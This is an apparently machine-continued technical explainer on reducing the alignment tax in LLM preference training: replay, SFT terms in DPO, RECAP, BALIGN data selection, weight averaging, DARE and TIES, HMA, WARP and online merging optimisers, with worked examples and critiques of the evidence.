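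Labellers liked the PPO-ptx models' answers about as much as those from plain PPO, but the PPO-ptx models did worse on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, the largest PPO model gave true answers 75.5% of the time and the largest PPO-ptx model 71.2%. Among the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the rate was 54.6% with PPO and 29.7% with PPO-ptx, slightly below GPT-3's 31.2%. This is probably because internet text contains the misconceptions, so training on it again preserves them as well as useful abilities such as French.

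Ouyang and colleagues also tried to fix the losses with the KL penalty alone. They took the 1.3-billion-parameter model, removed the pre-training term, made GPT-3 the reference model and raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, a hundred times its normal value. Scores on SQuAD and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. With pre-training text and $\gamma$ of at least 20, both scores recovered and the reward fell only slightly. This is good evidence that pre-training text gives a better trade-off between reward and benchmark scores, since no penalty setting they tried matched that combination, but the experiment covers only one small model and two benchmarks.

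### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

DPO has a related addition, an SFT loss on the preferred answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The SFT term is added because the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and that of the rejected answer by 7. The gap widens by 5, so the loss is the same as if the preferred answer had risen by 5 and the rejected one had not changed. But in the first case both answers have become less likely, and the probability has gone to other answers that nobody compared. The SFT term penalises the drop in the preferred answer, adding $2\lambda$ to the loss for this pair.

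Besides the KL penalty, Lambert lists two tools for controlling optimisation, a next-token accuracy term in DPO and pre-training gradients, but they protect different things. The next-token (SFT) term keeps the preferred answers likely, and if those are all English conversation, it does nothing directly for translation. It might add to the forgetting when the answers come from another model, because Chen and colleagues found that ordinary SFT on such answers caused large losses of ability.

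### How little a sample covers

Replay needs old data, and most people who fine-tune a model don't have it. Meta and Alibaba, for example, release the weights of Llama and Qwen without the text they were trained on. An outside developer has to guess which abilities matter and find public datasets that resemble the original material. (Lin and colleagues compared replay with weight averaging, which needs no old data at all.)

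OpenAI had GPT-3's pre-training data but repeated only a little of it during PPO-ptx training. Pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computation, and training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60. Even if OpenAI had used all 60 for replay, it would have repeated less than 2% of the original training.

Rare abilities are the most at risk. If one passage in a million exercises some ability, a random sample of two million contains two such passages on average and has a 14% chance of containing none. If only one passage in ten million does, the chance of none is 82%. The ability may still survive, because tasks share weights and a passage on one subject can help preserve another. Translation recovered substantially in InstructGPT even though the random sample didn't favour French. But developers can't count on this for an ability they haven't tested.

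### How much weight to give each ability

Replay also doesn't remove a real conflict between old and new goals. In the earlier example with two weights, the old loss was $a^2 + b^2$ and the new loss was $(a-3)^2 + b^2$. Training on the new loss alone ends at $a = 3$, $b = 0$, with a new loss of 0 and an old loss of 9. Adding the old loss with weight $\gamma$ moves the end point to $a = 3/(1+\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the new loss is 1 and the old loss is 4, and at $\gamma = 1$ both are 2.25. Someone has to choose $\gamma$, and if several abilities are replayed, someone has to choose a weight for each.

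Phan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, propose a method called RECAP that adjusts these weights during training. For each objective $k$, it compares the average loss over a recent window of steps, $\mu_k$, with the average over the window before, $\tilde\mu_k$. It also measures how much the loss fluctuates across both windows, $\sigma_k$. The score and the weight are

$$s_k = \frac{\tilde\mu_k}{\mu_k} + \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k + \tilde\mu_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{K e^{s_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

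where $K$ is the number of objectives and $T$ is 5 by default. An objective whose loss is falling or unstable gets more weight, and one that has levelled off gets less. The researchers' main example is the reward for putting an answer in the right format, which models learn quickly and which then needs little further attention.

RECAP was tested on models that handle images and text, with rewards for reasoning that a program could check. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained only on reasoning problems, its score on LISA, a test of picking out objects in images, fell from 65.1 to 57.6. Replaying perception data with equal weights brought it back to 65.2 but lowered the score on MathVerse, a test of visual mathematics, from 40.7 to 36.1. RECAP kept the reasoning gains, scoring 67.2 on LISA and 40.8 on MathVerse. Adding a KL penalty to equal-weight replay didn't improve the LISA score and lowered the MathVerse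 score to 34.0, which fits the InstructGPT result.

It is hard to see from the formula why RECAP does so much better than equal weights. Phan and colleagues report that late in training the ratio is about 1 for many objectives, while fluctuation is near 0 for format and about 0.3 for reasoning accuracy. If those were the only two objectives, their weights would be nearly equal, at 0.97 and 1.03. The formula can also respond the wrong way to forgetting. If the loss on an old ability rises from 1.00 in one window to 1.25 in the next, its score is about 0.88, while an ability that hasn't changed scores 1. RECAP therefore slightly reduces the weight on the ability the model is losing. The better results may be real, but they need repeating. Phan and colleagues expect similar gains with preference objectives but didn't test any.

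### Warning signs in a preference pair

Replay takes the preference data as given. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, instead look for the pairs that cause forgetting and leave them out. Their method, BALIGN, starts from the gradient of the DPO loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta m_\theta\big]$$

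Here $m_\theta = h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)$ measures how far the policy has moved towards the preferred answer, compared with the reference model. Each pair contributes a direction, $\nabla_\theta m_\theta$, and a weight, $\sigma(-\beta m_\theta)$, which shrinks as the policy learns the pair. Kim and colleagues use this to argue for three warning signs.

A **large reference margin** is a wide gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token under the reference model. If the model already strongly favours the preferred answer, training on the pair teaches it little but still changes its weights. If it strongly favours the rejected answer, reversing that preference arguably takes a large change.

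The gradient supports this less than they suggest. At the first step, $m_\theta$ is zero for every pair, so every pair has a weight of one half regardless of its reference margin. DPO also only requires the policy to move towards the preferred answer, not to reverse the reference model's ranking. A better argument might be that a large margin means at least one answer contains unlikely tokens, which tend to produce larger gradients.

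**A large difference in length.** Let $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ be the average change in log-probability per token for the preferred and rejected answers, $\bar r$ the mean of the two, $\Delta\ell$ the difference in length and $\bar\ell$ the average length. Then

$$m_\theta = \bar r\, \Delta\ell + (\bar r_w - \bar r_l)\,\bar\ell$$

If the preferred answer has 300 tokens and the rejected one 100, raising the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.01 nats gives $m_\theta = 2$. The loss falls although the policy has learned nothing about which answer is better.

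**High word overlap with general data.** Kim and colleagues use TF-IDF, a word count that gives rare words more weight, to compare each prompt and preferred answer with a sample of general benchmark data. They argue that training on texts that share many words updates the same parts of the network, so the updates interfere, while training on texts that share few words updates nearly separate parts.

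BALIGN turns each sign into a risk score, rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, adds them up and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. For Llama, a margin in favour of the preferred answer counts three times as much as an equal margin against it, because the researchers found such pairs riskier in practice. Scoring takes at most one pass of the data through the reference model and no extra training.

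### Testing the warning signs

To test each sign separately, Kim and colleagues sorted Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data by risk, divided it into five equal groups and trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each. Forgetting is the average fall, in points, across MMLU, ARC-Challenge, the instruction-following test IFEval, the coding test HumanEval and the school mathematics test GSM8K. Gain is the rise in preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer than to the rejected one. Each cell shows forgetting, then gain.

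| Risk group | Reference margin | Length difference | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
| Second | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| Highest | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

The reference margin is by far the most convincing sign that a pair will cause forgetting. Forgetting rises from each fifth of the pairs to the next and jumps in the top fifth, where the gain is also smallest, so a developer would lose little by dropping those pairs. The pattern for length difference is similar but rougher.

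Word overlap doesn't predict forgetting. It stays roughly flat across the groups and is highest in the second, which counts against the idea that shared words mean harmful interference. Word overlap is only a proxy for gradient overlap, and overlapping gradients do harm only when they conflict. A preference pair about arithmetic may well share many words with GSM8K and still improve the model's arithmetic. High overlap does predict a smaller gain, so Kim and colleagues describe it as a sign of weak preference learning. On Llama's helpfulness data, leaving the overlap score out of BALIGN cut the gain from 4.61 points to 2.39. Measuring the dot products between the gradients of preference pairs and general data would test the original argument directly.

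The main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with separate runs for helpfulness and harmlessness. The cells again show forgetting, then gain.

| Training data | Llama, helpful | Qwen, helpful | Llama, harmless | Qwen, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
| Random 5% | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
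| BALIGN's 5% | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

BALIGN removed at least 83% of the forgetting in each of the four cases and matched or beat the gain from the full dataset. It caused less forgetting than all nine of the more elaborate selection methods tested, though one of them, Selective DPO, had larger gains in two cases. BALIGN stayed on the frontier when Kim and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.5.

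However, training on a random 5% of the data already removed more than half of the forgetting. Each run made three passes through its data in batches of 128, so it took about 1,030 updates on the full helpfulness dataset and about 50 on a 5% subset. Much of the benefit could therefore come from training less, and a fair comparison would include checkpoints from early in the full run.

The evidence that BALIGN reduces forgetting more than a random subset does is also weak, because most of its advantage comes from HumanEval, which has only 164 problems. On Llama's helpfulness data, the BALIGN model solved nine more of these than the model trained on random pairs, which accounts for 1.1 of the 1.23 points between them. Across the other four benchmarks, BALIGN's average lead over random selection is less than 0.2 points in every column of the table. Retraining with a different random seed could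 easily change a lead that small.

The advantage in gain is larger, especially on harmlessness, but preference accuracy is a weak measure of alignment because the model doesn't write anything in the test. It can rank a pair correctly after both answers have become very unlikely, and what it would write instead might be worse than either. Rafailov and colleagues found that the share of pairs a DPO model ranked correctly was a poor guide to the quality of its summaries. The measure may also favour BALIGN, since pairs with a small reference margin and similar lengths have nearly equal total probabilities, so a small amount of training can reverse their order. Neither people nor a judge model compared the answers BALIGN's models write with those from a model trained on all the pairs.

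## Averaging the weights before and after training

Replay needs old data and changes the training run. Weight averaging needs neither. A developer takes the SFT model's weights $\theta_0$ and the weights after preference training $\theta$, and mixes them number by number:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the averaged model is the SFT model, at $\alpha = 1$ it is the fully trained one, and values in between undo part of the training. The result is a single model of the usual size, so running it takes no extra compute. Trying another value of $\alpha$ requires recomputing the average and evaluating the result, but not another training run. The method is crude but does surprisingly well against more elaborate remedies, although a single merge usually loses some reward as it recovers ability.

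### Why a point between two networks can work

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks normally produces a network with the abilities of neither. In a small network, for example, one hidden unit might respond to French and another to code. Swapping the two units, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. But averaging the original network with the swapped copy produces two identical units, each responding half to French and half to code, so the averaged network can no longer distinguish French from code.

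Models fine-tuned from the same starting point mostly avoid this problem, probably because fine-tuning changes the weights too little to rearrange what each unit does. Researchers call the relevant property linear mode connectivity, which means that performance stays high along the whole straight line between two networks' weights. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an empirical observation about models that share a pre-trained starting point. Because it isn't a theorem, a developer still has to test the averaged model.

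Connectivity explains why the averaged model still works, but the shape of the losses may explain why it offers a good trade-off. In the earlier example, the old loss is $a^2 + b^2$ and the new loss is $(a-3)^2 + b^2$. If the model instead starts at the old loss's minimum, $a = b = 0$, training on the new loss alone moves it to $a = 3$, and averaging gives $a = 3\alpha$.

| $\alpha$ | Old loss | New loss |
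|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 5.76 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.8 | 5.76 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 |

At $\alpha = 0.8$ the model keeps 96% of its improvement on the new task and avoids 36% of the damage to the old one. The last fifth of the change adds little to the new task, because the new loss is almost flat near its minimum, but it does the most harm to the old task. If training stopped while the new task was still improving steadily, undoing a fifth of the change would lose about a fifth of the improvement rather than 4%.

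In this example averaging uses no old data and reaches the same results as replay, which ended at $a = 3/(1+\gamma)$. This match depends on the two losses having the same shape. Suppose instead that the old loss is $a^2 + 10b^2$ and the new one is $(a-3)^2 + (b-3)^2$. Halfway between the two minima, the old loss is 24.75 and the new loss is 4.5. Replay with $\gamma = 0.2$ ends at $a = 2.5$, $b = 1$, where the losses are 16.25 and 4.25, so it does better on both. Averaging does worse because it moves both weights back by the same proportion, even though the old task is ten times as sensitive to $b$.

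### Delta parameters, DARE and TIES

A fine-tuned model's delta parameters are the difference between its weights and those of the model it started from, $\delta = \theta - \theta_0$. The averaged model is $\theta_0 + \alpha\delta$, so averaging shrinks every entry of $\delta$ by the same factor. Other merging rules treat some entries differently from others, mostly to combine several fine-tuned models into one.

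*Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DARE, short for "drop and rescale", which sets each entry of $\delta$ to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the remaining entries by $1/(1-p)$. This leaves the expected value of every entry unchanged. At $p = 0.9$, about nine entries in ten become zero and the rest become ten times larger. To merge several models, a developer applies DARE to each model's $\delta$ and adds the results to the shared starting weights. At $p = 0.9$, two models change the same weight only about 1% of the time.

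A model can still work after this because each output of a layer sums thousands of contributions, so the random errors largely cancel. If 4,096 entries contribute equally to an output, the typical error is about 5% at $p = 0.9$ and 16% at $p = 0.99$. *Language Models are Super Mario* reports that a model with 70 billion parameters could lose up to 99% of its delta parameters with minimal effect on performance, and that larger models tolerate a higher $p$. These results are for SFT models, and preference-trained models may behave differently. Dropping entries also doesn't remedy forgetting by itself, since the rescaling is meant to preserve the effects of fine-tuning, including any damage.

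*TIES-Merging* (Yadav and colleagues, 2023) deals more directly with conflicts between models. It keeps only the largest entries by absolute value in each model's $\delta$ and sets the others to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining entries across models and averages only those with the same sign as the total. In this invented example, each model keeps its two largest changes out of three.

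| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A's change | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Model B's change | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Plain average | 0.6 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| TIES | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |

Models A and B change weight 2 in opposite directions. A plain average leaves a small change that may not help with either model's task, while TIES keeps A's larger change in full and discards B's. When a developer merges an SFT model with its own preference-trained version, there is only one set of changes, so TIES has no conflicts to resolve. Both rules matter more for methods that merge many sets of changes, such as optimisers that merge during training.

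### How averaging compares with other remedies

Lin and colleagues tested many different remedies on the OpenLLaMA-3B model that got worse at reading and translation as its reward rose. They chose this model partly because its pre-training data is public, so they could also test replay.

| Remedy | What it does | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Uses a checkpoint from before the tenth and last round | After rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8 |
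| Weight penalties | Penalise distance from the SFT weights | Five strengths each for two measures of distance |
| LoRA | Restricts each weight matrix to a simple kind of change | Ranks from 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Penalises squared differences from the SFT model's outputs | Three strengths |
| KL penalty, with PPO | Penalises divergence from the SFT model | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Replay | Adds pre-training text | 0.25 to 4 times the preference data |
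| Averaging | Mixes the weights after training | $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only an addition to it, $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. For a 3,200 by 3,200 matrix, a rank of $r = 16$ leaves about 102,000 numbers to train instead of 10 million. Developers mostly use LoRA to save memory, but it also restrains training by limiting the change to a few independent directions, though it doesn't limit the size of the change. Lin and colleagues needed a rank of 512 to reach a reasonable reward when they applied LoRA only to the feed-forward layers, but a rank of 16 was enough when they included the attention layers.

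Every remedy reduced reward somewhat, but averaging the weights gave a better trade-off between reward and general ability than nearly all the methods that don't use pre-training data. This held for reading comprehension, common sense and translation.

The comparison probably favours averaging slightly. Each new penalty strength required another training run, while a new value of $\alpha$ required only an evaluation. This is a practical advantage of averaging, but it also meant that Lin and colleagues could trace its frontier more finely. More seriously, they tested the remedies that alter training by fine-tuning the SFT model on the best answers from the original run, rather than repeating the ten rounds of sampling for each remedy. Many of those answers came from later versions of the model, so the data was partly off-policy, and off-policy data has caused more forgetting in several other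 experiments. However, averaging also beat early stopping, which doesn't have this problem because its checkpoints came from the original run.

The KL penalty was also less effective than averaging, but the evidence is narrower. Lin and colleagues report the comparison only for reading comprehension, and they tested the weakest penalty, 0.05, only in combination with LoRA. They struggled to get PPO to work, so they restarted training from earlier checkpoints when it failed and took the best of three runs. With a coefficient below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its highest reward, and began refusing questions or stopping mid-sentence. Such instability can make the penalty's trade-off between reward and ability look worse than it needs to be, though the InstructGPT experiments also found that a strong KL penalty sacrificed a lot of reward to recover reading scores.

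Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed text covered too little of the original data. At the highest setting, they replayed 1.6 billion of 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 0.13% (the paper's figures of 0.01% and 0.03% don't match its own totals). The translation results are the stronger evidence for averaging, because common-sense scores barely differed between methods.

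They recommend $\alpha = 0.2$, saying it reduces the tax without hurting alignment. Under their formula, this would keep only 20% of the change from preference training, but the 0.2 is almost certainly the SFT model's share, so that 80% is kept. I infer this because models with ratios of 0.2 to 0.4 have rewards of roughly 6.6 to 7.0 in their charts, near the top of a range that starts at about 5. Keeping 80% also fits the simple example above, where undoing the last fifth of the move lost very little. Undoing more of the change recovers more ability but noticeably lowers the reward, and no single value of $\alpha$ gives the full benefit of both models.

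### Why some layers may be better to average

Lin and colleagues explain the success of averaging by the diversity of features in the merged model. A feature here is any clue that helps with a task, such as the shape or the texture of an animal when the task is to name it. Their simplified theory concerns two classifiers that each use $n$ features, of which $n_o$ are the same. Each feature fails with probability $p$, and accuracy is an increasing function $F_p$. If the two tasks have the same set of possible answers, then

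$$\text{accuracy of each} = F_p\big((1-p)\sqrt{n}\big), \qquad \text{accuracy of the average} = F_p\Big((1-p)\tfrac{\sqrt{2}\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\Big)$$

The averaged model is therefore as accurate as a single model with $2n^2/(n+n_o)$ features. If each classifier uses 20 features and they share none, the average performs like a model with 40. If they share 10, it performs like one with about 27, and if they share all 20 there is no gain. Sharing fewer features helps because different features are less likely to fail together. When the two tasks have no possible answers in common, one task's features aren't useful for the other, and averaging doesn't help.

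This theory can't be the whole explanation. It covers simple classifiers with independent features. In both of its cases, averaging never lowers accuracy on either task, so the theory doesn't explain why real averaged models lose reward.

The early layers of a language model handle basic features of words that reading, translation and conversation probably all need, so averaging those layers should help most. Lin and colleagues split OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time, while the other two kept their preference-trained weights. Averaging the first eight layers improved both reading comprehension and reward, and they found the same pattern with DPO and PPO. This could be because the tasks share those basic features or, more simply, because preference training had made unnecessary changes to the early layers and averaging removed some of them.

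Their improved method, Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA), gives each block $k$ its own ratio:

$$\theta^{[k]} = (1-\alpha_k)\,\theta_0^{[k]} + \alpha_k\,\theta^{[k]}, \qquad \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k = \alpha$$

The developer fixes the average ratio $\alpha$ and searches for the individual ratios that give the highest reward. In practice, Lin and colleagues generated answers with the preference-trained model, took about 2,000 from the 5,000 with the highest reward, and adjusted the ratios to make the merged model as likely as possible to produce them. With three blocks, the developer fits only three numbers.

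HMA had a better frontier than plain averaging for rejection sampling, DPO and PPO. Its weakness is the assumption that forgetting depends mainly on the average ratio. In the example where the old task was ten times as sensitive to $b$ as to $a$, the best solution moves $b$ back much further than $a$. HMA wouldn't find this solution, because it uses only the new task, which is equally sensitive to both. The experiments also show signs of this problem. Using six or nine blocks instead of three, at the same average ratio, raised reward and lowered reading comprehension, although the frontier was still better than with plain averaging.

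Using old tasks to set the ratios has the same weakness as replay, because it may do little to protect abilities the developer has no data for. Lin and colleagues tried AdaMerging, an earlier method that fits a separate ratio for every layer, with labelled reading comprehension questions. It protected reading comprehension but did little to preserve common sense.

They also applied HMA to two released models trained with DPO, Zephyr-7B-β and a similar model based on Google's Gemma-7B. GPT-4 judged the answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to GPT-4's. Each cell shows the score before and after merging.

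| Model | Win rate (%) | Reading (F1) | Common sense (%) | Translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.1 → 9.3 | 37.5 → 38.9 | 66.3 → 66.6 | 36.6 → 37.2 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3 → 11.5 | 41.2 → 42.5 | 66.3 → 66.4 | 38.1 → 38.7 |

Every score improved, but the gains in win rate are too small to establish an apparent exception to the rule that merging lowers reward. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so even the larger gain amounts to about ten answers and could easily be chance. If the gains are real, overoptimisation is a likely explanation. A DPO model trained past its best point would give better answers if its weights moved slightly back towards their earlier values, even as its implicit reward fell. In that case merging corrects for excess training, and an earlier checkpoint might have given some of the same improvement.

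### Merging repeatedly with WARP

If a single merge leaves too little reward, a developer can train again from the merged model. WARP (Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies), a method from Ramé and colleagues at Google DeepMind, repeats this process and averages weights at three points in each round.

During reinforcement learning, the KL penalty compares the policy with a moving average of its past weights instead of the SFT model. After every step, the reference weights become 99% of their old value plus 1% of the policy's. After 500 steps, less than 1% of the reference comes directly from the starting weights. The penalty therefore slows the policy but hardly limits how far it can eventually move from the starting weights, so the later merges have to bring it back toward them.

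The researchers run this training at least twice from the same starting point, changing only the order of the prompts, and merge the resulting policies. They found that the two sets of delta parameters, $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, were nearly at right angles to each other. Most of the weight change in each run was thus particular to that run, even though both had the same goal, which may help to explain why distance in weights is such a poor guide to forgetting. It also means that a plain average of two equally large changes is only 71% as long as either one. WARP uses spherical interpolation to restore the length. For an equal mix, with $\Omega$ as the angle between the changes,

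$$\theta_{\mathrm{merged}} = \theta_{\mathrm{init}} + \frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2\cos(\Omega/2)}$$

When $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are at right angles, the divisor is about 1.41 instead of the 2 used in plain averaging. The merged policy had a higher reward than either original, and a slightly higher KL divergence than a plain average. The advantage over plain averaging is smaller than it seems, because both rules add a multiple of $\delta_1 + \delta_2$ to the starting weights. If the angle is about the same in every layer, plain averaging gives a point on the same line, closer to the start.

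WARP then moves the weights back along roughly that line, keeping a share $\eta$ (usually 0.3) of the merged change. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so keeping 30% of the change keeps only about 9% of the divergence. Reward also falls, but by a smaller proportion. The next round of training starts from this point and regains the lost reward.

Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on Gemma 7B. With the SFT model as a fixed reference, reward levelled off at −0.62 for $\beta = 0.1$ and −0.46 for $\beta = 0.01$. With no penalty, KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps. The moving reference gave a better frontier between reward and KL divergence. Merging and moving back improved it again, as did merging up to five policies instead of two. Each of five rounds extended the frontier, though by less each time.

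The WARP researchers measured reward with the same reward model they used in training, and they acknowledge that it is reliable only at low KL divergence. Side-by-side comparisons are a better check. In these, a slight preference counted as 0.5, a clear one as 1 and a strong one as 1.5. Against Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, a single run with the moving reference scored 0.07, one round of WARP scored 0.13 and three rounds scored 0.18. The fourth and fifth rounds brought no further improvement. The three rounds, with two runs in each, took 46,000 training steps, about five times as many as the single run, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

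The evidence on general ability is encouraging but indirect. After three rounds of WARP, the model beat Google's released Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six benchmarks, with scores of 66.8% against 55.6% on GSM8K and 57.6% against 56.4% on MMLU. But Gemma 1.1 is a different finished model, not the SFT model that WARP started from, so the comparison can't show how much ability was lost in training or how much of that loss merging prevented. Ramé and colleagues rely on KL divergence from the SFT model to measure forgetting, and it was a good predictor in some experiments and a mediocre one in others. Scoring the SFT model and an unmerged policy of equal reward on the same six benchmarks would measure both the loss and the benefit of merging directly.

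## Merging at every training step

WARP merges weights after thousands of training steps. An optimiser can also merge at every step, so that each change to the weights combines an update aimed at raising reward with the earlier change from SFT. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) proposed two such optimisers, OnDARE and OnTIES, in *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, hoped the optimisers would let researchers "more boldly pursue reward maximization without concerns about model degradation". OnDARE beat the standard optimiser, AdamW, in most of their comparisons, but the gains were small, and the published settings make it doubtful that the merging caused them.

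### From one merge to one at every step

Lu and colleagues started from the weakness of merging only once, after training. They trained models with DPO and merged each with its SFT version, using plain averaging, DARE and TIES. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model, DPO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 10.7% to 11.7%, but all three merges lowered it to between 10.0% and 10.3%. They argue that a single merge only trades off the abilities of two finished models, so the merged model is unlikely to beat both.

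This argument doesn't always hold. In their own Llama-3-8B experiment, one DARE merge beat both parent models on the benchmark average, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, though by margins small enough to be noise. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) also found single merges that were more accurate than either parent. These merges recovered much of the calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) lost in alignment. Because that result concerns accuracy and calibration, a single merge may still reduce reward.

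To merge during training, let $\theta_{\mathrm{base}}$ be the pre-trained weights, $\theta_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ the weights after SFT and $\theta_t$ the policy's weights at step $t$. The SFT delta is $\tau = \theta_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \theta_{\mathrm{base}}$, and $u_t$ is the change that AdamW proposes. Applying a merging rule to the policy and the SFT model after every proposed change gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_{\mathrm{base}} + (1-\alpha)\,F(\theta_t - \theta_{\mathrm{base}} + u_t) + \alpha\,F(\tau)$$

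Here $F$ keeps some entries and sets the rest to zero, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the SFT delta. Lu and colleagues found this version unstable and hard to train. A likely reason is that $F$ acts on everything the model has learned since pre-training, so dropping most entries would reset most weights to their pre-trained values at every step. This version also requires storing a copy of the base weights.

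They therefore took the policy's past changes out of the merge and applied $F$ only to the new one:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + (1-\alpha)\,F(u_t) + \alpha\,F(\tau)$$

They justify this by noting that the optimiser has already merged the past changes. The base weights are no longer needed once $\tau$ is known, and training becomes stable.

But the relaxation also changes what the SFT term does. If $F$ keeps every entry, the original formula simplifies to

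$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + (1-\alpha)\,u_t + \alpha\,(\theta_{\mathrm{SFT}} - \theta_t)$$

The last term pulls the policy back towards the SFT weights. It is zero at the start, when the policy and the SFT model are identical, and grows as the policy moves away. In the relaxed formula, the last term is instead $\alpha\tau$ at every step.

Suppose a weight was 0 in the base model and 1 after SFT, and AdamW's update is zero. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the original formula leaves the weight at 1. The relaxed formula adds 0.01 at every step, so the weight reaches 2 after 100 steps. If preference training has moved the weight to 1.5, the original formula lowers it by 0.005, while the relaxed one still raises it by 0.01. The relaxed term counteracts preference training only where that training reverses the change from SFT. Otherwise it extends the SFT change, as if SFT had continued.

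### OnDARE and OnTIES

Both optimisers first compute an ordinary AdamW step, which divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of its size and multiplies the result by the learning rate. They then merge this step with the SFT delta in different ways.

OnDARE keeps each entry of $u_t$ and $\tau$ with probability $p$, then adds the two results with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$. (In DARE, $p$ was the probability of dropping an entry.) OnTIES keeps the fraction $p$ of entries with the largest absolute values in each of $u_t$ and $\tau$, and applies the same weights. If the two weighted entries for a parameter have the same sign, it adds them, and if the signs differ, it keeps the one with the larger absolute value.

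Here is one step with every entry kept and $\alpha = 0.01$:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW's proposed change | 0.004 | −0.002 | 0.001 |
| SFT delta | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Proposed change × 0.99 | 0.00396 | −0.00198 | 0.00099 |
| SFT delta × 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.003 | −0.002 |
| OnDARE's step | 0.00496 | 0.00102 | −0.00101 |
| OnTIES's step | 0.00496 | 0.003 | −0.002 |

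On weight 1, preference training and SFT push in the same direction, and both optimisers take a larger step than AdamW would. On weights 2 and 3 they push in opposite directions, and the SFT term is larger. OnDARE moves a little in the SFT direction, while OnTIES discards the proposed change. The example uses a large $\alpha$ to make the effect visible, but the values that worked in practice were thousands of times smaller.

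Lu and colleagues left out DARE's rescaling because it made training numerically unstable over many steps. Without rescaling, OnDARE at $p = 0.01$ applies 1% of AdamW's proposed changes at their normal size, so its average step is 1% as large as AdamW's.

The optimisers store $\tau$, which has one number for every weight in the model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number. DPO already stores the policy, the reference model, the gradients and AdamW's two running averages, so the extra memory is noticeable but not prohibitive. A developer also needs the base model's weights to calculate $\tau$ before training starts.

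The optimisers don't work with LoRA training unless the reference model was also trained with LoRA, because an SFT delta from full training has nothing that corresponds to LoRA's small matrices. As a result, many developers with limited memory can't use them. Lu and colleagues suggest combining their optimisers with GaLore, which saves memory by compressing gradients instead of restricting the weights.

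### Results with DPO

Lu and colleagues ran their main experiments on three reference models: Qwen1.5 with 1.8 billion parameters, Qwen1.5 with 7 billion, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained each with DPO on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs ranked by GPT-4. The answers came from other models, so the data was off-policy. The Llama model isn't a pure test of adding preference training to SFT, because Meta had already trained it on preferences.

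They tested each model on twelve public benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, instruction following, reading comprehension, knowledge and function calling (producing correctly formed commands for other software). They added their own test of code-switching, where a model slips into the wrong language partway through an answer. The benchmark average weights these seven categories equally. They measured conversation quality with MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0, both scored by GPT-4 models.

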